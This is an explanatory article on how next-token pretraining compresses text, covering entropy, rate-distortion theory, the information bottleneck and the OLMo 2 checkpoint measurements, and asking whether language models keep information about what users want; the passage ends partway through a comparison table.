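# What next-token training keeps and discards about human goals

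## What is being compressed when a language model is trained?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece. In pretraining, developers run the program over an enormous collection of text, called the corpus, and adjust its internal numbers so that the pieces that actually come next get higher probabilities. In post-training, they adjust it again, using instructions, human feedback or rewards, until it works as an assistant.

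The corpus is far larger than the model, so the model cannot store all of it, and pretraining scores it only on how well it predicts text. What people write depends a good deal on what they want, so the model may have to represent their goals to predict their words, or it may predict well enough without doing so. The difference matters to anyone who relies on an assistant to do what its users mean, or to notice the rare cases where a literal reply would do harm.

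A customer writes to an online shop's help desk, "Order 40718265 still shows as processing. The baby shower is on Saturday." She wants the gift to arrive by Friday or, failing that, a refund today so she can buy something in town, but she asks for neither. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) sorts indirect messages into requests for information, requests for guidance or action, and expressions of feeling, and hers could be read as any of the three.

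Her *goal* is the outcome she is trying to bring about, which is having a present to hand over on Saturday. Her *intention* is what she means to achieve by a particular act. She sends the message to make the shop hurry. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) uses "intent" similarly, to mean the communicative goal underlying a request. A *preference* is a ranking of options, such as a refund today above a delivery on Monday. A *value* is a lasting standard behind many such rankings, such as not letting a sister down. A shop could understand the customer's intention and still get her preferences wrong, by paying for express delivery that arrives on Monday.

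### Tokens and next-token loss

Language models work on tokens, which are common words and fragments of words. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, and Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, counted an average of 4.79 characters per token in a large sample of web pages. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.

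If a model gives the actual next token probability p, encoding that token takes log2(1/p) bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 takes 3, and one with probability 1/1000 takes about 10. Next-token loss is the average number of bits per token over a text, so three tokens that take 1, 3 and 2 bits give a loss of 2. A program that had learned nothing and treated all 100,278 tokens as equally likely would have a loss of about 16.6 bits. Pretraining lowers this loss. Scheibner and colleagues point out that next-token prediction is essentially the guessing game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, played with human subjects to estimate how predictable written English is.

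### Entropy and mutual information

No model can remove all of the loss. Suppose that after the words "The baby shower is on" the next token is "Saturday" half the time, "Friday" a quarter of the time and "Sunday" a quarter of the time. A predictor with exactly these probabilities has an average loss of ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits, and no predictor given only those words can do better. This minimum is the entropy, H = Σ p log2(1/p). A model that swapped the probabilities of Saturday and Friday would average 1.75 bits. Training can remove only the extra quarter of a bit.

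Mutual information, I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B), is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. Suppose half the people who write to a shop about a late order want it to act, and half only want to know where the parcel is. The uncertainty about what a writer wants is then 1 bit. Suppose also that half the messages mention a deadline, and that 90% of the writers who mention one want action, compared with 10% of those who don't. Knowing whether a message mentions a deadline reduces the uncertainty to 0.9 × log2(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log2(1/0.1), or about 0.47 bits. The mutual information between what the writer wants and whether the message mentions a deadline is therefore about 0.53 bits.

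Bits measure surprise, not importance. If the customer's eight-digit order number is random, it takes 26.6 bits to encode the first time it appears. When the shop's reply repeats the number, a model that uses the earlier occurrence saves nearly all of those bits. Knowing whether she wants action can save at most 1 bit over the whole reply, because that is a yes-or-no question. A good human agent would give her wishes far more weight, relative to the order number, than these bit counts do.

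### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

Arithmetic coding turns any next-token predictor into a file compressor. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it into slices as wide as the probabilities of the possible next tokens, and keeps the slice for the actual token. The sender then divides that slice the same way for each token that follows. Two tokens with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8 leave a slice 1/16 wide, and writing down a number inside it takes about log2(16) = 4 bits. The receiver runs the same model, reconstructs the same slices, and uses the number to read off the tokens. The file's length is the sum of the bits needed for each token, give or take a bit or two, so a lower loss means a shorter file.

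The equivalence is old, but Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tested it on large models in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. The common compressor gzip reduced the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia archive to 32.3% of their original size, while Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), reduced them to 8.3%. Chinchilla did this despite having to work in separate chunks of 2,048 bytes. Under the same restriction, gzip managed only 48.1%. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed text written by chatbots and roughly halved the files by first giving the model a small amount of extra training on the relevant kind of text.

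These figures assume that the receiver already has the model. When Delétang and colleagues added the size of Chinchilla to the size of the compressed file, the total was 140 times the size of the original text. For a model with 3.2 million parameters, including the model's size only raised the total from 17.0% to 17.7% of the original. Next-token loss doesn't count the model's size. Developers fix that size in advance, and training adds no penalty for storing more information within it, so the pressure to drop information comes from the size limit rather than a penalty on each bit stored. Theories of lossy compression such as the information bottleneck do penalize each bit, and anyone who applies them to language models has to account for that difference.

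### The corpus in the weights, the context in the activations

Writers use "compression" for two processes. Training compresses the corpus into the model's weights, the parameters that training adjusts and that then stay the same for every user. Each time the model runs, it also compresses the text in front of it, the context, into activations, which are temporary numbers that represent the text processed so far in summary form. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) describes weights as representing past data and activations as representing inputs that were not in the training data.

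In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate how much a model's weights can store. They trained small models on random sequences, which have no general patterns to learn, so every bit saved in encoding them must come from memory. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. By that measure, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, a combination they cite, has room for one bit per 520 tokens. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters and a corpus of 33 trillion tokens, which gives it room for about one bit per six tokens. These figures are extrapolations, since Morris and colleagues tested models only up to 1.5 billion parameters, but both are far below the roughly 3 bits an average token takes even at Chinchilla's compression rate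 on Wikipedia. On real text, they found that models memorise passages until they reach capacity. With more data than that, the models hold less about individual passages and more about general patterns.

Activations are compressed differently. The next-token probabilities come from the activations at the latest position, which can draw on stored entries for earlier tokens. Scheibner and colleagues found that even distant text helps prediction, with loss continuing to fall as the context grows to about 10,000 characters. A model they trained learned to use short contexts quickly and long ones slowly. One explanation they consider is that a hidden variable is common to the whole text, and a model can estimate it better the more of the text it has. The writer's purpose would be a natural candidate, though they did not look for it. Long contexts also take a lot of memory to store. *DeepSeek-V4*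 describes a model that merges the stored entries of a run of tokens into a single entry, a weighted sum with learned weights, and keeps only a short window of recent tokens unmerged. With a context of a million tokens, this merging and less precise storage together cut the memory to about 2% of what a common design needs.

The two compressions affect each other. Achille and colleagues proved that if a network's weights hold little information, by their measure, its activations must also ignore irrelevant variation in new inputs. Variation is irrelevant if it doesn't help predict the network's target. In pretraining the target is the next token, so a customer's goal is irrelevant wherever it makes no difference to the words that follow.

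Compressing files with a trained model is easily confused with the compression that happens during training. Delétang and colleagues kept the weights fixed and compressed new files without losing anything, because the compressed file uses extra bits wherever the model predicts poorly. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, describe training as lossy compression, in which some of the corpus is permanently lost. However, they measure the mutual information between activations and the text around them, not how much the weights have kept.

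### Four ways for a goal to go missing

Suppose the shop's assistant replies, "Your order is still processing." The customer's goal was lost somewhere, but we can't tell where from the reply alone. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* proposes a test based on replies, in which a model understands intent if it responds similarly to differently worded requests with the same intent, and differently when the intent differs. A model can fail this test for any of four reasons.

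**The information was never in the text.** If the customer had left out her second sentence, her message would have contained almost nothing about Saturday, and a larger model would not have helped. The model should then ask her. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) builds its task around this gap, dividing the information a good answer needs into what the user gives and what the assistant must infer or ask for. Sometimes the assistant can infer the missing information from the situation. In *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), for example, a user says "Turn on Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment and may still need calls from emergency contacts to get through. Training corpora have similar gaps. Conklin, in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, counts at least two losses before training begins, between what people think and what they put on the internet,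 and between the internet and the training data. Both losses are probably large for private messages to help desks.

A model can miss what someone wants because its weights never stored the relevant fact. To infer "needs it by Friday" from "baby shower", it needs some trace of the fact that guests bring presents to baby showers. English text often includes that fact but seldom describes the customs of small communities. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect models to leave out such rare facts first. It treats training as writing a two-part message: the model, then the corpus encoded with the model's help. When room in the first part is limited, the total is shortest if the model stores the most frequent regularities, starting with grammar, and leaves rare facts to the second part. In the paper's experiment with artificial facts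 about individuals, a few of whom came up very often and most seldom, small models learned only the frequent facts. Below a certain frequency, which depended on model size, they failed even on facts that had appeared many times in training. It is less clear whether knowledge of what people want behaves like knowledge of isolated facts, since the same want can recur in many different wordings.

**The activations for this context do not contain the relevant information.** The weights may hold all the necessary knowledge about baby showers, but the model may still fail to apply it to this message. The customer might have mentioned the date hundreds of pages earlier, in tokens whose entries the model has since merged. Or the context might be mostly order codes and delivery notices, so the activations that best predict the next token are about those.

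**The activations contain the information, but the model doesn't use it.** Researchers look for this case with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. How far to trust a probe is a separate question, but *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) gives an example of the case. Kwon wrote messages in which someone shares something they made, hoping for either recognition or criticism. Only an opening remark showed which they wanted, and the closing words were identical in both versions. In Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, a probe told the two apart every time, even for phrasings absent from its training, on which a word-counting classifier did no better than chance. Yet the model's replies gave unwanted feedback to about a third of the people who hoped for recognition. When Kwon added a direction closely related to the probe's to the activations,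 the share of those people who got a reply without unwanted feedback rose from 65% to 98%.

Probes found the same information, with 99% accuracy, in versions of two models that had only been pretrained, so in this instance pretraining had kept it. The gap between activations and replies appeared in only three of the six models Kwon compared. The other three already gave 82% to 93% of these people what they hoped for. In the two Qwen models with the gap, the intervention also suppressed most of the criticism that other senders had explicitly requested. Even for the models with the gap, "nothing reads it" is an overstatement. They criticised more often when the sender had asked for criticism, so the information did affect their replies, but too weakly to outweigh a tendency to offer feedback.

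## What do rate-distortion theory and the information bottleneck say will be dropped?

Kwon probed models that had only been pretrained and found that their activations held information about what the sender of a message was hoping for. But pretraining may not preserve every hope or goal in this way. The mathematics of lossy compression gives conditions under which dropping a piece of information from a summary must make predictions worse, and others under which it need not.

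Shannon's rate-distortion theory deals with summaries used to reconstruct the original, while the information bottleneck deals with summaries used to predict something else, such as the text that comes next. The bottleneck fits language models better, but rate-distortion theory is simpler and already shows that what gets dropped depends heavily on how errors are measured.

### The rate-distortion function

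Let X be the original, such as a photograph or a recording, and X′ the version that someone rebuilds from the summary. A distortion function d(x, x′) puts a cost on each mistake. For numbers, the usual choice is the squared error. The rate is I(X;X′), the number of bits that the rebuilt version keeps about the original. The rate-distortion function is the lowest rate at which the average cost stays within a limit D:

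R(D) = min I(X;X′), over all summaries with an average d(X,X′) of at most D.

A looser limit never needs more bits, and if the limit is loose enough, a constant guess will do and R(D) is zero.

Rate-distortion theory takes the distortion function d as given. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, use speech to show why the choice of d matters. A transcript takes orders of magnitude fewer bits than the recording and keeps all the words, but it loses the speaker's voice, which is a serious loss if the aim is to identify the speaker. They write that an arbitrary choice of distortion function is "in fact an arbitrary feature selection".

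### Reverse water-filling

For independent, normally distributed quantities, with distortion measured by squared error, the best summary can be worked out exactly. Suppose two such quantities have variances 4 and 0.25. With no bits, the best guess for each is its average, and the expected squared error equals the variance. Each bit used on a quantity cuts its error to a quarter, so extra bits reduce error most where the remaining error is largest. The best code therefore uses all its bits on the first quantity until that quantity's error falls to 0.25, then divides any further bits between the two.

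This rule is called reverse water-filling because it can be pictured as a water level, ν, that caps the error of every component. A component with variance λ above ν gets ½ log2(λ/ν) bits and ends with error ν. A component with variance below ν gets no bits, so its error equals its variance. At a water level of 0.5, the first component, with variance 4, gets ½ log2(4/0.5) = 1.5 bits, and the second, with variance 0.25, gets none. The total error is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

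Now suppose the source stays the same but errors in the second component count eight times as much. This is equivalent to multiplying the component by √8 and using ordinary squared error, so its variance becomes 0.25 × 8 = 2. At the same water level, it now gets ½ log2(2/0.5) = 1 bit.

| Weight on errors in the second component | Water level | Bits for the first | Bits for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
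| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 8, with a total of only 1.5 bits | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row shows what happens if the budget can't grow: the second component's half bit comes out of the first component's share.

*Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (Babaoglu, Chen and Khisti, 2026) uses the same rescaling to store a language model's weights in fewer bits. It bases the weighting on a sample of each layer's inputs, so an error in a weight counts more if typical inputs use that weight heavily.

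The measure of distortion can favour content that people hardly care about. Gong and Gong (2026), in *Making Language the Low-Rate Code of Vision*, consider image codes that a reader can cut off at any point. Suppose an image consists of the two components above, and its caption indicates only whether the second is positive. A code that is optimal for squared error spends its first ½ log2(4/0.25) = 2 bits on the first component, so those bits contain no information about the caption. With this construction, Gong and Gong prove that a code can be optimal for pixels at every length while its first half holds no information about the caption.

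When a code for real photographs is ordered by pixel error, its first bits go mostly to lighting and broad areas of colour, but they also carry some caption information. At a quarter of its full length, such a code held about 1.0 bit of information per caption token. A code that Gong and Gong trained to put caption content first held 2.8 bits per token at the same length. Its pixel reconstruction was 2.8 decibels worse at that length, but only 0.1 decibels worse at full length.

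Even the rule that small components get no bits depends on the measure used. In *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources*, Qian, Salehkalaibar and colleagues (2024) add a realism limit, which requires the rebuilt versions to have nearly the same statistics as the originals. As long as both the error limit and the realism limit bind, every component gets some bits, however small its variance.

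### The information bottleneck

Tishby and colleagues avoid choosing a distortion function by naming a target instead. For a language model, let X be the context, Y the text that follows and Z a summary of the context. The information bottleneck looks for the summary that minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z).

The first term counts the bits that the summary stores about the context, and the second counts the bits it provides about the future text. The number β sets how many extra bits of storage are acceptable for one more bit of prediction. At β = 0 the best summary is empty, and it becomes more detailed as β grows.

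A summary can't hold more information about what it predicts than it stores about the context. This follows from the data-processing inequality, which says that if A affects C only through B, then I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B). Once B is known, C adds nothing about A, so B and C together hold exactly I(A;B) bits about A, and C alone can't hold more than the pair. Since Z comes from the context alone, I(Y;Z) is at most I(X;Z), and also at most I(X;Y). Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, point out that, because of the first bound, an empty summary is always a best solution when β is 1 or less.

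Tishby and colleagues also derive the form of the best summary. It assigns a context x to a summary z with a probability proportional to p(z) × 2^(−βd), where d is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predictions from x and those from z. This is the average number of extra bits needed to encode what follows x when using the predictions from z instead of those from x. The measure follows from the objective; they didn't choose it in advance. Two messages that lead to the same probabilities for the following text get the same assignment, so the summary keeps nothing that distinguishes them, however different they look to a person.

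The information bottleneck replaces the arbitrary choice of a distortion measure, d, with the choice of a target, Y. *An Alphabet-Size Bound for the Information Bottleneck Function* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the target captures the objective truth about each data point, or at least reflects it on a training set. In pretraining, the target is whatever people went on to write. If the help-desk agents in a corpus ignored what their customers wanted, a summary can predict the agents' replies without retaining that information.

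### Sufficient and minimal summaries

A summary Z of the context X is sufficient for Y if it predicts Y as well as the full context does, so that I(Y;Z) = I(Y;X). The context itself is sufficient, but it usually contains much that the prediction doesn't need. A sufficient summary is minimal if it can be computed from every other sufficient summary, so it keeps only the distinctions that they all keep. Statisticians call it a minimal sufficient statistic.

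For predicting the next token, the minimal sufficient statistic is the list of next-token probabilities. It separates two contexts exactly when those probabilities differ. If the target is the whole future of a sequence, the minimal sufficient statistic groups together all pasts that give the same probabilities for what follows. *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* calls these groups causal states and relates them to the information bottleneck.

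Whether a summary is sufficient depends on how predictions are scored. *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (Sevetlidis, 2026) compares two inputs for which the probability of a "yes" is 51% and 99%. If the score counts only correct guesses, the best guess is "yes" for both, so a minimal summary merges them. Under logarithmic loss, which next-token training uses, the best prediction is the probability itself, so a sufficient summary has to distinguish the two inputs. In pretraining, a faint clue to what a customer wants is therefore relevant if it shifts the probability of any later word, even if the most likely word stays the same.

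### The excess-loss bound

How much prediction does an insufficient summary lose? The best prediction that anyone can make from Z uses the true probabilities of Y given Z. Its average loss is the conditional entropy H(Y|Z), as a lemma in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (2021) establishes. The best prediction from the full context has a loss of H(Y|X). The excess loss is the difference:

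H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z) = I(X;Y|Z).

The first step is valid because Z comes from X, so Z adds no information about Y once X is known. The second step is the definition of conditional mutual information. The excess loss therefore equals the information about Y that the full context X provides beyond the summary Z.

Sevetlidis checked the formula on artificial data in which the input had two parts. One part determined whether "yes" or "no" was more likely, and the other determined how likely that answer was, from 55% to 95%. A predictor that saw only the first part and a predictor that saw both were each right 75% of the time, but the first had a loss of 0.811 bits and the second had a loss of 0.727 bits. The gap of 0.084 bits matched the formula to three decimal places.

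Now let F be any feature of the context, such as whether a customer mentions a deadline. The excess loss splits into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

I(X;Y|Z) = I(F;Y|Z) + I(X;Y|Z,F).

The first part is the predictive value of F, the number of bits by which F would improve predictions made from Z. It can't be larger than the total excess loss. If a summary has an excess loss of 0.02 bits, no feature it discarded could have improved the predictions by more than 0.02 bits. The same limit applies to all the discarded features together, since F can stand for any combination of them.

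The bound also holds for an imperfect predictor. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, write a network's loss as H(Y|Z) plus a penalty for using the wrong probabilities. That penalty is never negative, so the network's actual excess loss is at least as large as the excess loss in the formula.

For goals, though, the bound is weak. An average excess of 0.1 bits per token adds up to 20 bits over a 200-token reply, while knowing whether a customer wants the shop to act can save at most 1 bit. Even if it saves the full bit, the excess must be below 0.005 bits per token before the bound rules out that a summary has lost that knowledge entirely. Nobody can directly check whether the excess is that small for human text, because the true H(Y|X) is unknown and a model's loss gives only an upper limit on it.

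The bound also guarantees only that losing a feature with high predictive value raises the loss. A feature with no predictive value can disappear entirely without raising it. Suppose every agent in the corpus answers from a template that depends on the order's status and not on what the customer wants. A summary that records only the status then has zero excess loss. If the status is unrelated to what customers want, the summary holds no information about what they want, even when they spell it out in their messages.

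Detail that the task doesn't need can disappear, but it doesn't have to, because a summary that copies the entire message also has zero excess loss. In another experiment, Sevetlidis trained a network to give the more likely answer and passed all the information it used through a single noisy number. Other predictors trained on that number lost only 0.025 bits compared with predictors that saw the full input. A minimal summary would have lost 0.091 bits, so the number still held most of the detail that the network's own task didn't need.

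### A one-bit intention

Suppose half the customers with late orders want a refund and half want to know where the parcel is. Each customer says in her message which she wants, and that choice is one bit of information. In 99% of cases, the next token of the reply is "the" for both groups. In the remaining 1%, it is "refund" for the first group and "tracking" for the second.

If the context shows when the intention matters, the summary can include it in only that 1% of cases. Compared with a summary that marks these cases but omits the intention, including it takes an average of 0.01 more bits of storage and improves prediction by an average of 0.01 bits. This changes the bottleneck objective by 0.01 − 0.01β, which is an improvement for any β above 1.

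Marking the cases is also worthwhile here because the next token reveals them. The mark and the intention together take 0.091 bits to store and provide 0.091 bits about the next token. Kolchinsky and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the context fully determines the target, any β above 1 keeps everything the target requires. The result would not apply if "refund" and "tracking" also appeared at random in the other 99% of cases. The next token would no longer identify the cases that matter, and a summary that didn't already mark them would need a higher β to keep the intention.

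If the summary has to be complete before anyone can tell whether the intention will matter, keeping the intention adds 1 bit to every summary, and the gain is still only 0.01 bits. The objective changes by 1 − 0.01β, so keeping the intention lowers it only if β exceeds 100.

Recording the intention less precisely to save bits would not help. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) describes a channel that passes a symbol on with a fixed probability and otherwise outputs a blank. This channel multiplies any information about the symbol by exactly that probability. Here the probability is 1%, so each bit the summary holds about the intention contributes a hundredth of a bit to prediction. The best summary therefore holds no information about the intention when β is below 100 and all of it when β is above 100.

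Wu and colleagues show that such thresholds exist in general. The threshold is the inverse of the highest ratio of I(Y;Z) to I(X;Z) that any summary can reach. Wu and colleagues trained networks with a bottleneck to tell handwritten zeros from ones after flipping 20% of the labels at random. The networks did no better than guessing with β below 3.25, and their accuracy rose sharply above it. Polyanskiy and Wu's results imply an ideal threshold of 1/(1 − 0.4)², or about 2.8, for two equally common digits, which is fairly close to the 3.25 observed. With much noisier labels, the networks' threshold was around 500.

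The threshold of 100 in the example assumes that the target is a single token. Pretraining scores every token that follows, and a summary of the customer's message can help predict all of them. If each of the next 100 tokens has an independent 1% chance of depending on the intention, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. Carrying the bit then gains 0.63 bits, and the threshold falls to about 1.6.

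What gets dropped also depends on the model's design. A model that stores a separate entry for every earlier token can go back to the customer's message when the intention becomes relevant, if those entries still contain it. This resembles the case where the context shows in time what matters. A model that merges old entries, like DeepSeek-V4, can use only what the merged entries keep.

### Goals are never observed

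In the example, the message states the intention, so a summary could copy it. Usually a goal G exists only in the writer's head. It affects the message X, and the model's summary Z depends on the message, so the data-processing inequality gives

I(G;Z) ≤ I(G;X).

No summary can hold more information about the goal than the text X does, however large the model is. *On Experiments* (2025) derives the same inequality for any hidden state that an observer knows only through the outcome of an experiment. If the customer's earlier emails were in the training corpus, they are also part of X.

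In the earlier example of late orders, knowing whether a message mentions a deadline provides 0.53 bits about what the customer wants. If nothing else in the messages bears on the question, no summary can hold more than that. Noise lowers the limit. Polyanskiy and Wu show that when a yes-or-no signal comes out wrong 10% of the time, at most 64% of the information gets through. A summary that misrecords whether a deadline was mentioned 10% of the time can therefore hold at most 0.34 bits about what the customer wants, and the exact figure is 0.32.

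Someone could make the goal itself the target. Gong and Gong point to an older problem, remote source coding, which measures distortion on a hidden variable that the encoder can access only through the data. With logarithmic loss, this problem is the information bottleneck with the hidden variable as Y. The excess loss would then be I(G;X|Z), the information about the goal that is in the message but missing from the summary. Pretraining instead lowers I(X;Y|Z), where Y is future text. With the template replies, the excess loss for text is zero even if the summary has lost everything about the goal. If replies do depend on what people want, lowering the loss on text also recovers information about goals, but only as much as helps predict the wording of the replies.

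### Where real training departs from the theory

Next-token loss does not penalise stored bits, so a model may keep information that would be dropped under the theory. Kolchinsky and colleagues observe that ordinary training corresponds to an infinite β in the objective above. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits through a layer of two noisy units. Identifying one of ten digits takes about 3.3 bits, but without a storage penalty the layer held about 11.5 bits about each image. Adding even a small penalty removed the surplus.

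The information bottleneck doesn't exactly describe the size limits on a language model's weights and activations. We would have to measure trained language models to find out whether they still come close to its solutions.

A penalty on storage doesn't always determine which information is dropped. When Kolchinsky and colleagues penalised the square of the stored bits, one network sorted the ten digits into three groups, with 1 alone, 7 alone and the other eight together. Other runs with the same penalty grouped the digits differently. Because all ten digits are about equally common, singling out a different pair satisfies the objective about as well. Two goals that are equally useful for predicting text could be interchangeable in the same way, even if one matters far more to the person who has it.

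Tishby and colleagues also assume that the probabilities of contexts and continuations are known, and leave estimating them to learning theory. A language model has to learn them from a finite corpus, which adds to its loss. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) bounds this extra loss by the information that the data provide about the unknown parameters, divided by the number of examples. In many settings the bound shrinks to zero as the data grow. With few examples it can be large, so a model may miss a predictive feature because it hasn't seen enough cases.

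Kolchinsky and colleagues note that if each input appears only once in the training data, its output looks certain even when it isn't. Most long passages of text are unique, so a bottleneck computed from the corpus's raw frequencies would treat every continuation as fully determined. For any β above 1, it would then keep whatever identifies the exact words that followed, which amounts to memorising the corpus.

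Finally, H(Y|Z) is the loss of a reader with unlimited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) criticises Shannon's measure of information for assuming such readers, and proposes a measure of what a reader with limited computation can learn. One of its examples is a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a short starting number into a long string of digits. If the context contains the starting number and the program, the digits that follow have no entropy, but they look random to any practical language model. Part of a real model's excess loss may therefore come from patterns that no model of its size could use, which makes the bound on discarded features even looser.

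The same assumption affects what counts as kept. If a summary stores a customer's wish in a scrambled form that only an enormous computation could undo, I(G;Z) is as high as if the wish were written out. But the network's later layers can do only a fixed, modest amount of computation, so they would predict no better than if the wish had been dropped.

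## Do language models approach the information-bottleneck limit?

Next-token loss doesn't penalise a language model for the bits it stores, so it doesn't push the model towards the bottleneck's best summaries. But some researchers have argued since 2015 that trained networks end up close to these summaries. They first tested the idea on small classifiers, and in 2026 Conklin and colleagues tested it on language models with billions of parameters.

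### Fitting, then compressing

A neural network processes its input in layers, each working on the previous layer's output. In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015), Tishby and Zaslavsky treated each layer's activations as a summary Z of the input X and suggested that a well-trained layer should approach the bottleneck's limit. Each layer can then be described by its input information, I(X;Z), and its output information, I(Y;Z), where Y is the answer the network has to predict. During training, each layer traces a path on a graph of these two numbers, called the information plane.

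Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, plotted such paths for 50 small networks trained to give a yes-or-no answer for each of 4,096 artificial patterns. To count bits, they divided the range of each unit's activation into 30 equal bins. The layers gained information about the output during a fitting phase of a few hundred passes through the data. They then lost information about the input during a much longer compression phase and finished very close to the bottleneck's limit.

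Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the second phase, compression, to random noise in training. Each training step uses a small random batch of examples, so its direction is partly random. Once the error is low, the random part dominates and the weights drift. They argued that this drift favours weights that keep little information about the input, and that the resulting compression largely explains why networks do well on examples outside their training data. But when they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed information about the correct answers.

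### Disputes over activation functions and bins

The networks in these experiments used tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) reports the same two phases with tanh units, but not with rectified linear units, which output zero for negative numbers and leave positive ones unchanged. With rectified units, the measured information about the input rose throughout training. Saxe and colleagues traced the difference to the way outputs were binned. As the weights of a tanh unit grow, nearly all its outputs move close to −1 or 1 and fall into the two end bins, so the measured information drops to about 1 bit. A rectified unit has no upper limit, so its outputs keep spreading over more bins.

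Noise was not necessary for compression either, since the tanh networks compressed about as much when every training step used the whole training set. Saxe and colleagues also found that some networks generalised without compressing, while others compressed without generalising well.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that in a tanh network without internal noise, different inputs almost always produce different activations, even if the differences are tiny. With 4,096 equally likely input patterns, the activations therefore carry 12 bits of information about the input at every step of training. The rise and fall that earlier researchers plotted came from sorting the activations into bins, and reflected how tightly the activations clustered.

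Goldfeld and colleagues then added noise to the units, which makes the information they carry about the input meaningful and able to change. A noisy tanh network compressed as activations for inputs with the same answer clustered together. Constraining the weights prevented both the clustering and the compression, and accuracy was 98% with the constraint and 97% without it. They also found compression in a linear network and in one with a variant of rectified units, so the type of unit alone doesn't determine whether a network compresses.

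Later work has not reached a consensus. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review, describes the results for classifiers as inconsistent. According to *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023), Geiger concluded in a 2021 review that compression was more likely absent than present, and Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen found compression consistently only in the output layer. The choice of estimator still matters. In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025), an estimator without bins showed no interpretable pattern in image classifiers, but showed a mild compression phase in the language model BERT during additional training.

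Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, may also compress less because each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work suggesting that carrying the input forward this way inhibits compression.

Total compression may be the wrong measure of whether a model keeps information about human goals. Saxe and colleagues trained networks on inputs, only some of which were relevant to the answer. During fitting, the networks' information about the irrelevant inputs fell even as their total information about the input rose. A language model could likewise lose information about what a customer wants while storing more about her message overall, or it could compress the message heavily and still keep what she wants.

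### Measuring a model with billions of parameters

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's method takes too much memory for a large language model, so Conklin and colleagues used an estimator from Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, a doctoral thesis. It works in four steps:

1. Scale the activations for each token at each layer to a vector of length 1, which leaves only a direction.
2. Draw 100 reference directions at random and compute how closely each vector aligns with each of them.
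3. Convert the 100 results into shares that add up to 1, with larger shares for closer directions. A temperature setting, which depends on the number of dimensions, controls how sharply the shares favour the closest directions.
4. Average the shares over all tokens in a layer, and divide the entropy of this average by its maximum, log2(100) or about 6.6 bits.

To measure how much information a label gives about the activations, Conklin and colleagues repeat the fourth step separately for the tokens with each label. They average the results, weighted by how common each label is, subtract that average from the overall entropy, and average the differences over layers. Suppose there are four reference directions, and half the tokens are labeled "refund" and half "tracking". If the "refund" tokens divide evenly between two directions and the "tracking" tokens between the other two, the overall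 entropy is 2 bits and the entropy within each group is 1 bit. The label then gives 1 bit of information, or 0.5 after dividing by the maximum of 2.

Ideally, X would be all the text before a given point and Y all the text after it. Most long passages occur only once, though, so Conklin and colleagues use n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. With token labels, X is the current token and Y is the next one. With trigram labels, X is the current token and the two before it, and Y is the next three. They tried labels of up to four tokens. They sampled 10,000 passages of up to 512 tokens from C4, a broad crawl of the web. They present the results as comparisons between models on the same sample, not as estimates of the true entropy.

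### The OLMo 2 checkpoints

OLMo 2 is one of the few model families whose developers publish checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during pretraining. In the 7-billion-parameter version, input and output information first rose together. As the loss began to level off, input information fell while output information, measured with token labels, stayed about the same. With trigram and four-token labels, input and output information both fell. The 32-billion-parameter version followed a similar path. The pattern also appeared when Conklin and colleagues used 50 reference directions instead of 100, and when they replaced the web text with chat data or exam questions.

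The 1-billion-parameter version completed the first phase, but then moved back and forth while slowly drifting away from the limit. Bhatia (2026) attributes this to training on 4 trillion tokens, far more than a model of that size can hold. The article, *Why the researchers at Cohere and Princeton think AI learns by forgetting*, is about a podcast interview with Conklin and his co-author Tom Hosking.

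Size alone doesn't explain the failure, because other models in the paper's appendix behaved differently:

| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Late in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | about 43 | still expanding |
| Pythia 1.4B | about 210 | compresses |
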